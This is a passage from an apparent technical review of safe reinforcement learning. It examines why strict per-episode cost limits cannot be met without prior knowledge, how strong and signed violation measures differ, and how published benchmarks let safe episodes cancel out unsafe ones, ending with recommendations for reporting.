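Before the first episode, the robot's algorithm assigns each door a probability of being chosen, and at least one door, D, has a probability of 1/2 or more. Suppose both doors are safe in building X, and building Y is the same except for a staircase behind D. By premise 2, the robot has seen nothing that distinguishes X from Y, so it uses the same probabilities in both. By premise 3, it might be in Y. Its expected cost there is at least 1/2, so it exceeds the limit by at least 1/4 in its first episode, even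 though the other door is safe. The same argument applies to an algorithm with different probabilities, with the staircase behind whichever door it chooses with probability 1/2 or more.

More computation doesn't help, because the robot has no data to compute with. A looser limit can help. With b = 1/2, choosing a door by coin flip would meet the limit in both buildings. But if only one of ten doors is safe, the expected cost of any first policy, averaged over the ten possible positions of the safe door, is 0.9, so it is at least 0.9 for one of those positions.

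A known safe policy removes premise 3. If the robot knows that the left door is safe, it can use that door forever and never exceed the limit. Premise 2 still holds, so buildings with and without a staircase behind the right door look identical until the robot tries that door. The unused cost allowance lets it do so occasionally. If it takes the right door with probability 1/4 in each episode, its expected cost per episode is at most 1/4 in either building, and it first tries the door after four episodes on average. The algorithm S-OPS randomizes in a similar way. However, only the expected cost stays within the limit, because the robot discovers any staircase by falling down it.

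When b = 0, the robot has no allowance for exploration, so it can never try the right door. If that door is safe and would yield one more parcel per episode, the robot's regret is K after K episodes. A known safe policy therefore makes safety possible, but the robot can't learn anything new about a harm that must never happen unless premise 2 is also removed. A camera, an accurate simulator or a reliable floor plan could remove it.

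Some algorithms have guarantees for every episode. For example, the theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that with high probability every policy the learner selects meets the limit on expected cost, though the cost of a single run may still exceed the limit. By the argument above, any such theorem for a strict limit requires assumptions about the environment that exclude buildings like Y.

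Without prior knowledge, a learner can still be safe in most episodes. Müller and colleagues describe a simple way to turn a bound on strong violation into a bound on the number of episodes with any violation at all. If the strong violation is of order K^α, the designer tightens the limit by a margin of K^((α−1)/2). Every episode that breaks the true limit then exceeds the tighter one by at least this margin, so the number of unsafe episodes is at most

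K^α / K^((α−1)/2) = K^((1+α)/2)

If we ignore constants, a √K bound over a million episodes gives a margin of about 0.03 and at most 32,000 unsafe episodes, or 3%. Müller and colleagues' own K^0.93 bound allows up to 617,000, or 62%.

### Objections to strong and last-iterate measures

Strong violation gives an excess of 4 in one episode the same score as an excess of 1 in each of four episodes. This is right for the power line above, but many harms grow faster than the excess. If an excess of x does 2^x − 1 units of damage, the single large excess does 15 units and the four small ones do 4 in total. A designer who knows the damage function can add up the damage directly, because damage is never negative and so can't cancel. A designer who doesn't know it can count the episodes whose excess is above each of several tolerances, and others can use those counts to estimate the total damage once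 the function is known.

Strong violation is needlessly strict for budgets, as the advertiser's weekend spending shows. Changing the episode instead of the measure may fix this. If one episode is a week with a limit of 70 euros, the advertiser can move money between days, and strong violation records only the weeks that went over budget. This works when the budget has a natural period. If it has none, and any later saving can offset any earlier excess, signed violation is the better choice.

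A more serious problem is that asymptotic bounds may exclude nothing over any realistic number of episodes. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated robots, trains each learner for 500 million steps. That would be 500,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, far more than the number of operations a hospital performs. The bound for CPD-PO excludes the highest possible cost only after about 640 billion episodes, even in a problem with 50 states.

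This objection is correct, but it does not favor signed bounds, because they also hide large constants. A strong bound at least rules out endless alternation. Finding out how unsafe a particular run was requires measuring the violations in that run.

The objection that last-iterate guarantees ignore harm during training has less force while training takes place in a simulator. But Ray and colleagues expect more training to move into the real world, because it is hard to simulate how people and AI systems interact.

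An operator can also test a final policy without a theorem. If none of 300 independent test runs is harmful, the operator can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of runs are harmful. The operator can't use repeated runs to check the training phase this way, because any harm during training has already happened.

### What benchmarks record

Ray and colleagues' Safety Gym benchmark records the average reward and average cost per episode, and the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. They point out that the average training episode satisfies the limit if the cost rate times the average episode length is at most the limit. This is the same as a signed violation of zero or less. They acknowledge that a run with large oscillations can have the same cost rate as a steady run, which is clearly preferable, and that a very long run can "average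 away" bad behaviour early in training.

Their score for the final policy does use a positive part, max(0, average cost − limit), but only after averaging over episodes, so episodes below the limit can offset episodes above it in the same run. They calculate the score for each training run before averaging over runs and tasks, so runs cannot offset each other. For example, if two runs have average costs of 35 and 15 and the limit is 25, their method gives an average excess of 5, whereas averaging the costs first would give 0.

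PPO-Lagrangian, a standard multiplier method, had a final excess only 2.6% as large as that of unconstrained PPO. This figure does not reflect the oscillations that Stooke and colleagues later found in Safety Gym with standard multipliers.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends the benchmark and compares 16 algorithms. Its main tables list average cost as a fraction of the limit of 25, so a value of up to 1 counts as safe. In these averages, low-cost episodes and random seeds can offset high-cost ones. Ji and colleagues write that all the safe learning algorithms keep average cost within the limit on velocity tasks, where robots must not move too fast. The algorithm TRPO-Lagrangian does so only on average over the six tasks, at 0.98, because lower costs on other tasks offset its cost for the humanoid robot, which is 2.38 times the limit.

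A separate chart in the same paper divides costs during training into categories such as "Strongly Unsafe" and "Strongly Safe", showing differences that averages would hide. PPO-Lagrangian had a larger share of both than CPO, a method that limits each policy update, while a PID multiplier reduced the strongly unsafe share.

Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 vary in how they measure safety. Tomilin and colleagues average the cost of the final policy over 128 episodes and call it safe if the result is below 25. Their formal definition requires the expected cost to stay within the limit from every starting state, but in an average over episodes, low costs from easy starts can offset high costs from difficult ones. They cover violations during training in an appendix.

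*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) also judges safety by average cost and notes that this does not show whether each state was safe. Its learners train on a fixed dataset, so training causes no new violations.

Some theoretical work also still uses measures that allow cancellation. In the experiments of *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026), each iteration has 48 episodes. The paper subtracts the limit from each iteration's average cost, adds up the differences, and only then takes the positive part, as Liu, Li and Yang do. Taking the positive part of each difference before adding them up would need no extra data.

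Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaged the ten highest costs. On three navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25, this tail cost was 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit for all nine combinations of algorithm and task. In eight of them, the average cost also exceeded 25, so reporting the average alone would have revealed the problem. The exception was CPO on PointGoal1, which had an average cost of 19 and a tail cost of 139, and earned only about a tenth of the reward of the best algorithms.

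Even average costs can differ a lot between evaluations. On PointGoal1, TRPO-Lagrangian's average cost was 0.91 times the limit in Ji and colleagues' tables and about 1.9 times in Tetteh and Fleming's. Differences in training may explain this, and so may the fact that Tetteh and Fleming tested policies with their randomness switched off.

Counts and rates avoid most cancellation:

- *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the percentage of policies during training whose estimated cost was within the limit.
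- *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (2025) plots the running number of violations, which later caution cannot reduce.
- *SB-TRPO* reports a safety probability next to average cost, and marks methods whose probability is below 50%.

A low violation count can still mislead if the learner has stopped doing its task. In *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning*, the method with the fewest violations did not earn an acceptable reward. In the driving simulator used in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), adding signals from a vision-language model lowered the catastrophe rate on the hardest tasks from 31.6% to 19.4%. But 28.6% of the new method's episodes had no cost and very little reward, compared with 5.2% for the standard method. Most of the new method's low-reward episodes came from two of its ten training runs, so those two passive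 runs may account for part of the apparent gain in safety.

| Work | Safety figure | Can safe episodes offset unsafe ones? |
|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues | Cost rate over training | Yes |
| Ray and colleagues | Excess of the final policy's average cost | Yes within a run, no between runs |
| Ji and colleagues | Average cost | Yes |
| Ji and colleagues | Shares of safe and unsafe results in training | No |
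| Tomilin and colleagues | Average cost of the final policy | Yes |
| *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* | Positive part of the summed violations | Yes |
| Tetteh and Fleming | Average of the ten highest costs | Only among those ten |
| *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* | Share of safe policies in training | Only for the same policy |
| *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* | Number of violations in training | No |

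### What to include in a report

To rule out cancellation, researchers have to take positive parts or count violations before they average over episodes, training runs or tasks. Zhang and colleagues define two figures that together mostly meet this requirement: the share of training episodes above the limit and the average excess of those episodes. Their product is the average excess over all episodes, and multiplying that by the number of episodes gives the realised counterpart of strong violation. This works only if the second figure is averaged over the unsafe episodes alone, so a report should state which episodes that average includes.

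Realised excess still counts unlucky episodes from policies whose expected cost is within the limit. Estimating v_k takes several episodes with the same policy, and the estimate is biased upward. If a policy's expected cost is exactly at the limit, noise puts its estimated cost above the limit about half the time, and taking the positive part keeps only those errors. The average false excess for such a policy is about 0.4·σ/√n, where n is the number of test episodes and σ is the standard deviation of cost per episode. For the even mix, σ is about 2.2, so ten test episodes per policy add about 280 to the measured strong violation over 1,000 policies, and 1,000 test episodes per policy add about 28. A report should therefore give n and σ along with the total.

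*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* runs separate test episodes after each training episode, which is harmless only in a simulator. Ray and colleagues instead recommend measures that cover everything the agent did in training. In a real building, one could replace the test episodes with averages over blocks of consecutive training episodes, provided the blocks are much shorter than an oscillation. If a block were as long as a full cycle, the safe half would again cancel the unsafe half.

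A useful report would include:

- the strong violation during training, with the number of episodes behind each estimate
- the number of episodes above the limit, and above at least one higher threshold at which serious harm begins
- the highest cost, or the average of the worst tenth
- the reward for the same episodes, to reveal learners that avoid harm by doing nothing
- all of these figures for each training run separately, and for the final policy apart from the training phase

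Authors cannot foresee every reader's safety requirement. If they also publish the cost and reward of every episode, in order and labelled by training run and policy, readers can calculate the measure that fits their own requirement.
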